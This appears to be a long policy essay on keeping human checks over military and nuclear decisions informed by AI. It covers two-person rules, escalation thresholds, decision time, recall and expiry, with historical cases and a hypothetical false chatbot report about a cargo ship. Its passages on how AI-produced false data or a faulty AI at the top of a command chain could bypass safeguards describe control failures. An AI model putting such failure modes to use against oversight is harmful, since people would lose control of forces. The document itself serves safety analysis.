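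One remedy for diffused responsibility is to give each person a separate question. One officer could trace the claim to its source, another could judge how the other state would react, and a lawyer could assess whether the act was legal. Each would then know that nobody else was doing that part. But only one person would be looking for each type of error, so a false claim about a cargo would again have a 20% chance of getting through in the example above. For the most dangerous acts, two people should probably each trace the claim before seeing the other's answer.

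### The submarine B-59

The most famous story of a second person preventing the use of a nuclear weapon comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and called for the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was on board and helped dissuade him. In the popular version, firing required the consent of Savitsky, Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Arkhipov refused.

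Much of this is uncertain. The version that made the story famous comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept group. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* places the crisis underwater, with the batteries nearly flat, the temperature at least 45°C, and men fainting from the bad air. The Americans were dropping explosives, and Savitsky could not reach Moscow. He ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting that they would die but sink all the American ships. He then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decided to surface.

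Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the critical moment after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, recounts his version. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky believed this was an attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower (the raised platform above the hull), saw that the Americans were only signaling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

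Anatoly Leonenko, an officer in charge of torpedoes on B-59, gave a slightly different account, which Peace News takes from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. In Leonenko's account, Savitsky did reach the control room and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Arkhipov shouted down to stop them. Peace News suggests that the stories may be compatible, with Savitsky calling for the torpedo once underwater and again on the surface. None of the men who described a nuclear order witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo.

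The rule that three men had to agree is also doubtful. Peace News states it as fact, but Orlov described Savitsky as consulting the other two and then deciding himself, and the National Security Archive's account doesn't mention a vote. Arkhipov doesn't seem to have described having a veto either. He suggested in 1997 that if the submarine had dived believing it was under attack, this would have meant war, in which a commander could use his weapons.

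In Orlov's version, the three officers shared the same heat, foul air and lack of news, which could have led them all to the same mistake. They made the right decision anyway, perhaps because arguing gave Savitsky time to calm down. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov had better information because he could see the American signals from where he was. He also had the standing to call a captain back, which a junior officer might have lacked. Either way, the episode supports having a second person who can see something different and isn't afraid to speak. It is weak evidence for a formal rule of consent, because there may not have been one.

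### Safeguards that commanders resist

A commander's subordinates can also be a safeguard, but *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how AI could remove them. Today an order passes through many people, who turn a general instruction into specific tasks. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is "manifestly unlawful". If drones replace the pilots, and software then replaces the officers who direct the drones, everything below the remaining commander will obey. A hacker, a plotter or a faulty AI system that gained control at the top would control the whole force.

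Torges proposes three safeguards, modeled on those for nuclear weapons:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which codes can verify.
- Containment means limiting how much of the force any one person or system can direct, and avoiding a weakness that all the parts share.
- Soundness of command means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

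Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. Because commanders usually have to agree to any such limit, it may never be adopted. American nuclear history fits this prediction. Dumbacher notes that past reforms, such as the electronic locks used on weapons from the 1960s on, were meant to stop unauthorized launches and accidents. None of these reforms required a second person to approve a president's order.

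Only soundness of command would have helped much with the Chinese ship. The order to the aircraft was presumably genuine, and the operation was small enough to fit within any sensible limit on one commander's forces. Even a right to refuse unlawful orders would probably not have stopped the boarding, since it would have looked lawful to anyone who believed the report. Subordinates would also need a right to ask what an order is based on, because a legal order can still be mistaken.

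### Bills on nuclear first use

Members of the US Congress have tried to limit by law the president's power to order a nuclear strike alone. The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in January 2025, would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. It defines a first strike as one that the president orders before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. A launch based on an unconfirmed warning would therefore be illegal without Congress's approval. The rule is useful against false alarms because the two officials would have to confirm that a strike had occurred, not just support the president's decision. However, the bill does not say whether missiles still in flight count as a strike, so two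 officials misled by the same screen might confirm an attack that wasn't happening.

The *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which Representative Scott Peters introduced that May, would instead require the secretary of defense to certify to four congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal". His office argues that the country now has "minimal safeguards" against an ill-conceived nuclear strike. But the bill exempts launch on warning, when early-warning systems have detected a missile heading for the United States or an ally. In practice, this would exempt a response to a convincing false alarm, since nobody would know in time that it was false. The secretary would also certify only the decision, not the intelligence behind it, and a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses.

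Neither bill has become law. Dumbacher says few members of Congress have signed on to such legislation and thinks it unlikely to advance, although 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. The Congressional Research Service also lists *H.R. 8902* (2022), which would have required the secretary of defense to notify Congress before a nuclear strike without a declaration of war. The bill, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, would not have given members a vote on the strike. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) described bills on reports, briefings and talks with Russia and China, but none that would require a second person to approve a launch.

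Some other nuclear states give more people a role, at least formally. Pakistan assigns the decision to a committee chaired by the prime minister. In Russia, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but outsiders don't know whether the president needs either of them to agree.

### Specialists between the software and the leaders

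*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls for more attention to "integrators", specialists who fit an AI system into a military or government organization. Integrators would not approve military actions themselves. They explain to developers how leaders will use the system, and help leaders understand and question its output. The paper recommends educating and employing integrators for decisions about whether to resort to force, and offers ten principles to guide their work.

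Their example of what happens without integrators is a 2025 group chat that did not involve AI. Senior American officials discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. A phone had stored the journalist's number under an official's name after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but nobody had asked whether an ordinary phone with automatic contact updates was suitable for planning an attack.

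An integrator might have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship in a similar way, for example by setting up the chatbot so that its claims stayed marked and linked to their sources when an analyst pasted them into a report. Some later reviewers would then open the sources, which could make the reviewers' mistakes less alike. But integrators have a harder job with AI advice than with encryption. A code has clearly failed if an enemy reads a message and acts on it, but after a war that an AI system recommended, nobody can know what would have happened without the war. Integrators could also cause the same errors at every headquarters if one team set up all the software the same way.

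### Boardings, air strikes and other acts short of nuclear use

No general two-person rule seems to cover the other acts that could start a war. The nearest American equivalent is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Markey's bill quotes. It allows the president to send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific authorization from Congress, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. As written, it requires Congress to agree to much more than the use of nuclear weapons. But presidents of both parties have ordered limited attacks without asking Congress first, and the government could argue that boarding one merchant ship does not count as hostilities.

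Such operations usually pass through several headquarters, and military lawyers often review them. Each review is a chance to catch an error, but the reviewers may all start from the same report, and lawyers mainly ask whether the act would be legal if the report were true. AI may also reduce the number of people who could catch an error. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect humans to keep the final decision when AI gives advice on the resort to force, but note that it may displace some of the people further down the chain. A junior analyst who would once have read the manifest might have said that the cargo looked ordinary. That analyst had no formal power to stop a boarding, so no rule about sign-offs would require the military to replace them.

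## Escalation thresholds: which acts need higher approval

An *escalation threshold* is the point beyond which an act needs a higher authority's approval. It lets a navy leave routine boardings to its captains while requiring a superior's approval for dangerous ones. A military can base the threshold on the type of act, the target, the strength of the evidence, or the estimated chance that the act will lead to a wider conflict. The table applies an invented rule of each kind to the Chinese ship.

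| Basis | Example of a rule | Who would have decided on the Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Type of act | Boarding a foreign ship without its flag state's consent goes to a regional commander, and a missile strike goes to the defense secretary | The regional commander |
| Target | Any force against a nuclear-armed state's ships or troops goes to the president | The president |
| Strength of evidence | An act that depends on a single source goes up one level | The usual officer, if the staff judged the report by its appearance; someone one level higher, if they traced the claim |
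| Chance of escalation | An act with more than a 1% chance of starting a fight with another state goes to the president | Depends on who made the estimate |

An officer does not need a chatbot to know that an operation is a boarding or that the ship is Chinese. Rules based on the act or the target would therefore have required higher approval even though the report was false. Such rules need careful wording because many Chinese-owned ships fly other countries' flags.

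A rule based on the target also covers acts that look ordinary. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI system with the authority to attack satellites that help to aim conventional weapons. The attack would not be nuclear, but the other side might see it as a strategic threat if its nuclear forces used the same satellites. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

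A rule that sets the approval level by the strength of the evidence is more vulnerable to a machine's error, because the error may be what makes the evidence look strong. A government most needs to know the chance of escalation, but nobody can measure it. The *Yinhe* dispute ended peacefully, which suggests a low chance of escalation for the 2026 boarding, but the United States was not fighting a war in the region in 1993.

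A more senior officer may also believe a false report, and someone quite senior may already have approved this operation. An act that crosses a threshold should require a new check of the claim as well as approval from a more senior officer.

### Rules of engagement, cyber operations and civilian deaths

*Rules of engagement* are a military's orders to its forces about when they may use force. The details are mostly secret, but the basic structure of the American rules is public. Commanders may always defend their units against an attack or an imminent threat. Many other uses of force need permission from higher up, sometimes from the defense secretary or the president.

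Leaders can also reserve the decision on a particular act for themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy personally chose the first ship that the US Navy would board, the *Marucla*. It was under Soviet charter but flew the Lebanese flag, so boarding it would show that the blockade was real without putting American sailors on a Soviet ship. The day after the boarding, the Navy dropped explosives near the Soviet submarine B-59 as signals, but the crew may have taken them for an attack. A list of acts that need higher approval can miss dangerous ones like this, because whoever writes it has to guess what the other side will find dangerous.

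The exception for self-defense is necessary, but a false warning of attack can turn an act that needs permission into one that doesn't. The captain of the *Vincennes* did not need permission to fire, but according to the Navy's investigation, he told his superior's headquarters of his plan. The staff there agreed, on condition that he warn the aircraft first. They relied on the ship to identify the aircraft, so their approval added no protection against the ship's mistake.

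In 2012 President Obama signed a directive on cyber operations, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year. It required the president's approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, serious damage and significant retaliation against the United States. The threshold therefore depended partly on the risk of escalation. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with one that reportedly lets the president delegate many of these decisions to the defense secretary.

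Some militaries require higher approval for attacks they expect to kill many civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all, though the rule may have discouraged commanders from proposing others. A limit based on civilian deaths would be a poor safeguard against starting a war. Boarding a ship might kill nobody and still provoke China, but under such a limit the decision would stay at the lowest level.

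None of the well-known public rules requires higher approval because AI supplied the information, though a secret rule may. Proposals tend to regulate the software instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for stricter oversight of AI in nuclear command systems where a failure could directly affect escalation, and suggests testing the systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such testing would help a military decide whether to adopt a system, but it would not require a higher officer to approve any particular decision.

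It would be better to raise the approval level whenever the case for an act depends on a claim that no person has confirmed, whether from a chatbot or a rumor, than to raise it for every report that involved AI. The latter would probably not work, because senior officers would get far too many referrals and analysts would have a reason to hide their use of chatbots.

### How sure the decision-maker should be

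Whoever makes the decision needs a standard for saying yes. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *C* the cost of acting on a false report, and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it is a mistake only if the report is false. Holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

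*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

If wrongly boarding the ship would be nine times as bad as letting a real weapons cargo through, the report must be more than 90% likely to be true to justify boarding. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. In the earlier example of a search of all ships, flags from three independent sources made a ship about 91% likely to be guilty, enough to pass the 90% threshold but not the 99% one. The rule can also favor acting on weak evidence, which is roughly the argument for launch on warning. If ignoring a true report would be nine times as bad as acting on a false one, a probability just over 10% is enough.

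For an act that could start a war, *C* depends heavily on a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose that the loss from missing the cargo is 1 unit, the diplomatic damage from a mistaken boarding is 3, and a war with China is 10,000. If a mistaken boarding could not lead to war, the threshold would be 75%. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war, *C* would be 13 and the threshold about 93%. With a 1 in 100 chance, *C* would be 103 and the threshold about 99%. Two officers could agree about the evidence and still disagree about boarding, because one thinks a mistaken boarding is ten times as likely to lead to war as the other does.

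The formula includes no harm from acting on a true report, but China might resist a boarding whatever the ship was carrying. *M* should therefore be the harm from ignoring a true report minus the harm from acting on it. If *M* is zero or less, no amount of evidence justifies the act. In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped the *So San* and found North Korean Scud missiles bound for Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because it had no legal grounds to seize the missiles and Yemen, a partner against terrorism, had protested.

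Commanders can often check before they choose. If *p* is 95% and *C* is nine times *M*, acting at once passes the test but still has an expected harm of 0.45*M*. A check that would settle the question is worth making if it would do less harm than that. Delaying the boarding of a slow cargo ship by a few hours would probably do much less.

People in different jobs will choose different values for *C* and *M*. A commander with orders to stop weapons shipments answers for the ones that get through, while diplomats deal with the results of a wrongful boarding. Political leaders answer for both, so they should set at least a rough ratio for each kind of act, preferably before an alarming report arrives. The false report about the ship made the claim look probable, and because the supposed cargo was nuclear, it also made *M* look large. A false report can therefore lower the standard of proof it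 has to meet by describing a more frightening threat.

The value of *p* should not simply be a model's stated confidence. Suppose a chatbot marks claims as 95% certain, but only 70% of them are true. A commander with a 90% threshold who trusted the mark would act on all of them and be wrong 30 times in 100. Checking such a figure takes a long record. To be 95% sure that a tool's "99% certain" claims are wrong no more than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 of them in a row without an error, and no navy has searched that many ships for nuclear components on a chatbot's advice.

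Lin warns that a leader at the end of an automated warning chain might get a high-confidence recommendation and have no other information to judge *p* by. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training scenario for a real attack. This assumes the AI would have received only the contaminated data, without the separate sensor readings that reassured the officers.

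### A yearly limit on the risk of accidental launch

A government could also set a limit on the risk from its whole system. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose this for nuclear weapons. They argue that promising to keep a human in the loop gives a false sense of security because it does not guarantee a low risk of accidental launch.

Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first mostly prescribed safety equipment, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen, on average, less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. A target like this gives operators more freedom to choose how to meet it. The commission compares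 it to requiring that a skydiver's parachute open above 5,000 feet, without specifying whether a rip cord or an automatic device should open it.

Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree, for example, to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one failure and branches at each point where a safeguard might stop it. One of their examples starts when an AI system invents data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may compare it with the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data may lead to a recommendation to strike.

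To illustrate such a tree with invented numbers, suppose the AI makes an error of this kind once in ten years. The automatic checks miss one in 100 of these errors, the operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the rest. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. Now suppose the operators start using the same AI to check its own warnings, and so miss half of the errors that reach them. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000. A full assessment would also add the risks from every other initial failure.

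Nobody could confirm such a low figure from experience. Even if the chance of an accidental launch had been 1% a year, the world would have had about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. The estimate must come from the tree, and some of its branches are very hard to measure. Tests can show how often software invents an object, but not how often a frightened president would order a strike. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and recommends precaution. Shared causes of failure have been a problem for power stations too, as in 2011, when a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at Fukushima.

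Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They would keep several layers of safeguards, and they concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find it too high even at its lowest achievable level. The method is more reliable for comparing two designs than for certifying one as safe. In the invented example, letting the operators rely on the same AI multiplies the risk by 50 even if the figures for the other steps are badly wrong. That increase would be a good reason to reject the change, whatever the total risk turned out to be.

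### Firebreaks and the presumption against escalation

Other proposals would block the most dangerous steps altogether. European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* announces a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to develop a menu of specific policies for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The project is named after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading. The partners plan to assess the policies for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The announcement does not list the policies, so it offers no threshold to evaluate yet.

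Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls for layers of firebreaks to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorized role. Restricting a tool's access is a familiar task in computer security, but blocking escalatory actions is much harder because escalation depends on how another government reacts. A list of forbidden actions would be easier to program, but it would miss any action that nobody had thought to include.

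Neither kind of firebreak would necessarily have stopped the boarding. The chatbot was presumably authorized to answer the analyst's question, and people took the remaining steps. A more useful firebreak would have kept an unconfirmed AI-generated claim out of the systems officers use to plan operations.

The just-war tradition, a long-running moral debate about when and how states may fight, has a principle that applies more directly to the boarding. It discourages limited force, such as a raid or a single missile strike, when that force is likely to lead to open war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, cites Daniel Brunstetter's argument that decisions about limited force should start from a "presumption against escalation". One way to apply this would be to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Officers who wanted to board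 the Chinese ship would have had to explain why China was unlikely to respond with force, instead of waiting for a colleague to object.

Renic expects that using AI to estimate the chance of escalation will produce false confidence, even though AI can search more data than any staff and doesn't feel panic or a desire for revenge. Wars differ too much for past cases to be a reliable guide, and data about weapons and money leave out willpower and luck. American leaders in the Vietnam War relied on statistics and underestimated their enemy's determination. Renic also warns that working closely with a machine could strengthen "action bias", an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing.

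The same criticism applies to the decision rule, since nobody knows the true chance of war, but a rough range can be enough. In the example above, any chance of war between one in 1,000 and one in 100 gives a threshold between 93% and 99%. A single unconfirmed answer from a chatbot should not meet even the 93% threshold.

Critics of separate moral rules for limited force say such rules make it too easy to justify violence short of war. Renic sympathizes with this criticism but would keep the presumption against escalation. This is reasonable, because a military can use the presumption as an extra reason to refuse an act without accepting that limited force needs less justification than war.

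### Staying below the line, moving it, and adding up

A known threshold may encourage an adversary to act just below it. In May 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said that a deliberate act that killed a Filipino in the South China Sea dispute would be very close to an act of war. Less than three weeks later, Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes confronted Philippine boats near a disputed reef, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The Chinese crews may not have had the warning in mind, but they used a good deal of violence without killing anyone.

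Marcos was describing how his country might respond to an attack. An approval threshold instead determines who decides on a country's own acts, so a government can keep the details secret to give an adversary less to exploit. An adversary that discovered the threshold could still act quickly while the local commander waited for the capital's answer. The right of self-defense covers the most dangerous cases. In other cases, a government may have to accept that it will sometimes respond too late.

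Leaders can also lower a threshold that they find too restrictive, as the United States did for cyber operations. The New York Times reported that within hours of the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel gave mid-ranking officers the authority to order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives each. Lowering a threshold can be justified if a real attack makes delay much more dangerous. But a false report of an attack creates the same pressure to lower it, and officers may use their new authority before anyone discovers that the report is false.

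A threshold can also lose its effect without anyone deciding to change it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a discussion among more than 60 specialists, recommends clear limits on AI in functions related to nuclear launch. It also recommends preventing "function creep", in which tools for lower-risk work, such as maintenance, spread into more sensitive decisions. In a similar case, an analyst used a general chatbot to identify a suspected nuclear cargo.

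A government could partly protect a threshold by letting only the authority that approves acts above it change it, in writing and for a limited period. A regional commander then could not change the threshold during a tense week, although a president still could.

Acts that each fall below the threshold for higher approval can add up to a serious danger. A commander might reasonably approve one boarding that has a 0.5% chance of leading to fighting. If the chances are independent, 100 such boardings have about a 39% chance of leading to fighting at least once. The chances may not be independent, because the other government is also counting the boardings and could treat the tenth as part of a campaign.

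A yearly limit, like the one Saltini and Pan propose for accidental launches, would show how these small risks add up. If a government accepted a 2% chance per year that boardings would lead to fighting with China, four boardings at 0.5% each would reach the limit, and a fifth would need the president's approval. These percentages would be guesses, so a simpler rule could count the operations against each country and require the president's approval for every one after the fourth. Someone would have to keep a single count for all the commands involved.

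## Time to decide and the power to call an action off

Human approval can catch a machine's error only if the person approving the action has time to finish checking the information. During the false alarm of 1979, NORAD needed about six minutes to conclude that no missiles were coming. A leader with a five-minute deadline would have had to decide before NORAD finished checking, no matter whose approval the rules required.

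### A nuclear alert in minutes

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes how an American alert would run. Satellites and radars report a possible attack, and warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary assessment. Officers then connect the president with advisers. The head of Strategic Command explains the options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds, and the president may have six minutes or less to decide. Sending the order takes a couple of minutes. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision.

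The table subtracts the fixed steps from the flight time of an incoming missile.

| | Missile from the other side of the world | Missile from a submarine closer to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First assessment | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Sending the order and emptying the silos | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for everything else | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

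"Everything else" includes detecting the launch, confirming it by radar, gathering the advisers and briefing the president. Radar confirmation can use up much of the 22 minutes. If the radars first detect the warheads 15 minutes before impact, only 10 minutes remain before the order has to go out. Estimates of the time left for the president vary, presumably because they allow different amounts of time for the earlier steps. The Congressional Research Service (2024) puts it at less than 10 minutes, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, at two or three minutes at best.

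Most decisions about force allow much longer. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress ordered, distinguishes decisions that leaders must make in minutes from those that allow hours or days. According to the study, a president is most likely to consider prompt nuclear use after an adversary has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and would then have hours or days to decide. There is usually also time when the target is a building, which doesn't move, or a cargo ship, which takes more than eight days to cover 3,000 nautical miles at 15 knots.

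Conventional operations have short deadlines mainly when a target is moving or seems about to attack. In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed 10 civilians. The commander responsible for the strike said his forces "did not have the luxury of time" to study the pattern of life around the target (Stewart and Hinds, 2023, *Algorithms of war*).

### Firing before the warheads land

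A government that launches on warning fires after a warning of an attack but before any warhead has landed, while one that retaliates after impact waits for the explosions. A false warning can cause a launch on warning but not retaliation after impact, because no explosion follows a false warning. In a pre-emptive strike, a government fires before its enemy has launched anything.

The United States keeps the option of launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. Blair thinks practice differs from this policy, because exercises still press the president to decide quickly. He quotes Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch".

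The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from missiles in silos, because silos are fixed targets. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move if they get enough warning.

Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of launching the silo missiles before an attacker's warheads arrive, because an attacker that could not count on destroying the missiles would have less reason to attack. Taking the missiles off alert could also make a crisis more dangerous, because an enemy might strike before the missiles were ready again. They rate the chance of a massive launch when there is no real threat as extremely low, because officers have caught every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision.

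Blair would scrap the silo missiles and give up launch on warning. The submarines can wait months for orders, so a president who waited could still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues themselves support part of this argument when they call American nuclear forces "highly survivable". In the decision rule for thresholds, *M* is the harm from ignoring a true report. If the submarines survive, *M* is only the extra harm from answering later. That is small compared with the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, so a warning would have to be almost certain to justify a launch.

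This reasoning fails if an attack could kill the president and cut off contact with the submarines, because waiting might then mean never retaliating. Blair wants to make the command system harder to destroy, as do Chambers and colleagues. If the system is as dependable as American officials say, the case for giving up launch on warning is stronger than the case for keeping it. If it isn't, strengthening it would give the president more time to decide than any improvement in warning software would.

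### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian and American team launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and distance resembled those of an American Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object then separated into several sections. A Trident launched from that area could have reached the Russian mainland in 10 minutes, according to Frontline's *A close call*.

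Petrov had doubted his computer partly because it showed only five missiles. In 1995 a single one was enough to cause alarm, because Russian planners feared an American attack might begin with one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind their radars.

The scientists had notified about 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. A Russian newspaper later reported that the notice gave the launch site but not the time, which depended on the weather.

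Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents conflicting accounts of how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with the defense minister and generals. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated the briefcase automatically, but that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. Podvig thinks the alarm probably got no further than the early-warning army's command center, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

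Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate the incident. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power, and the forces that ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated its danger 3 out of 10, and said that Russia's system was not designed to respond to a single missile and that its standard procedure was to wait for explosions on Russian soil.

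Podvig's version fits better with what we know of the procedures, though Yeltsin's statement is hard to dismiss entirely. In both accounts, a few minutes of tracking solved the problem by showing that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The useful corroboration was the notice, which the Russian government already had somewhere. A second sensor would not have helped much at first, because the launch was real.

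### When waiting for a person means losing

The most serious objection to human approval is that a side that waits for a person will lose to one that doesn't. This is correct for some acts, since a short-range missile may arrive before a commander has understood the warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes American rules from 2011, since possibly replaced, that set different standards for different threats. For missiles aimed at forces in a region, commanders wanted the fastest possible warning and accepted more false reports, but warning of a nuclear attack on the United States had to be unambiguous. The distinction is sensible because a false regional alarm may only send soldiers to a shelter.

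Firing an interceptor automatically is riskier. In 2003, Patriot batteries defending against missiles shot down friendly aircraft. Stewart and Hinds report that a later investigation found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". Automatic fire is easier to justify when a crew can keep other aircraft out of the area.

Some cyber defense also has to be automatic. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about 10 minutes. Software has to disconnect infected machines before officials could meet to approve it, and its mistakes mainly cause outages at home. Retaliating against another country's network is different, because investigators may need weeks to establish who was responsible, and an attacker can route an operation through a country that had nothing to do with it.

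The objection fails for boardings, for most planned strikes, and for nuclear retaliation by forces that can survive an attack. Spending another day checking the Chinese ship's manifest would not have given China a military advantage.

The hardest case is a strike on missiles that an enemy seems about to fire. Chambers and colleagues say the window could be minutes or hours and that intelligence about the enemy's intentions would often be ambiguous. Waiting could cost many lives, but a mistaken strike would start the war it was meant to limit. A government can reduce this pressure in advance by dispersing and protecting its forces. Handing the decision to a machine would help only if the machine judged the enemy's intentions correctly, and the evidence about those intentions is the weakest.

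### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that it can process data faster and leave people more time to think. Agahi notes that analysts may struggle to keep up with the satellite and radar data that arrive in a crisis. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, rates AI decision-support tools as relatively low in risk and likely stabilizing, but advises against automated retaliation.

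In a missile attack, AI could give leaders only a little more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues point out that the missile's flight time limits how long leaders have, so even perfect detection would provide only "additional seconds or minutes". Amoroso and colleagues' objection that leaders may spend the saved time checking the AI also applies here.

Starting an alert sooner can also mean starting it with worse evidence. Blair writes that the growing number of missile tests has led Strategic Command to begin some alerts before anyone has confirmed an attack, or even before a missile has been launched. As a result, officers have told presidents about ambiguous threats several times. An AI system that detected suspicious preparations earlier could allow more time to decide but also cause more false alarms.

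Where hours or days are available, AI could save much more time, but commanders may use it to act faster. Stewart and Hinds, advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, say that moving faster than an opponent is probably the most common reason for using these systems. They also doubt that fast analysis followed by a pause gives the same understanding as a slower process. Planners learn about a situation by working through it, and collecting some information can't be sped up. AI can't shorten two days of watching how civilians move around a target, and old footage won't show what has changed since it was recorded.

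The Iran war supports their doubts, since strikes came at a very high rate while Maven was producing target lists faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that people may have to rely on AI just to keep up with the pace AI has created. To keep the saved time for judgment, a military could require a minimum wait between an alarming report and any action based on it, except in self-defense. Faster analysis would then leave more of that wait for checking.

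### Recall, override and expiry

**Recall** gives leaders more time to reconsider after they give an order. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites and called them off shortly before they were due. Trump said he had asked how many people would die and found the estimate of 150 disproportionate. American bombers would need about eight hours to come within range of their nuclear targets, according to Blair, and could turn back during that time. Recall requires working communications, and it cannot undo the other side's reaction to aircraft already on their way.

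A *manual override* lets a person on the loop stop the system, but it is of little use to a missile-defense crew with only a few seconds to act. Sometimes it is easier to slow the person down before they act. Under the 2011 rules that Hayes describes, operators of the regional warning system had to take two separate actions to send a missile report in peacetime. In a crisis or war, the site commander could drop the second-action requirement, which removed the protection when a false report would do the most harm.

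With *automatic expiry*, an order lapses unless someone renews it. American bombers in the Cold War worked similarly. After a warning, they flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. An order to board a ship could lapse after six hours unless an officer confirmed that someone had checked the original source. However, an enemy could stop an operation by jamming the radio.

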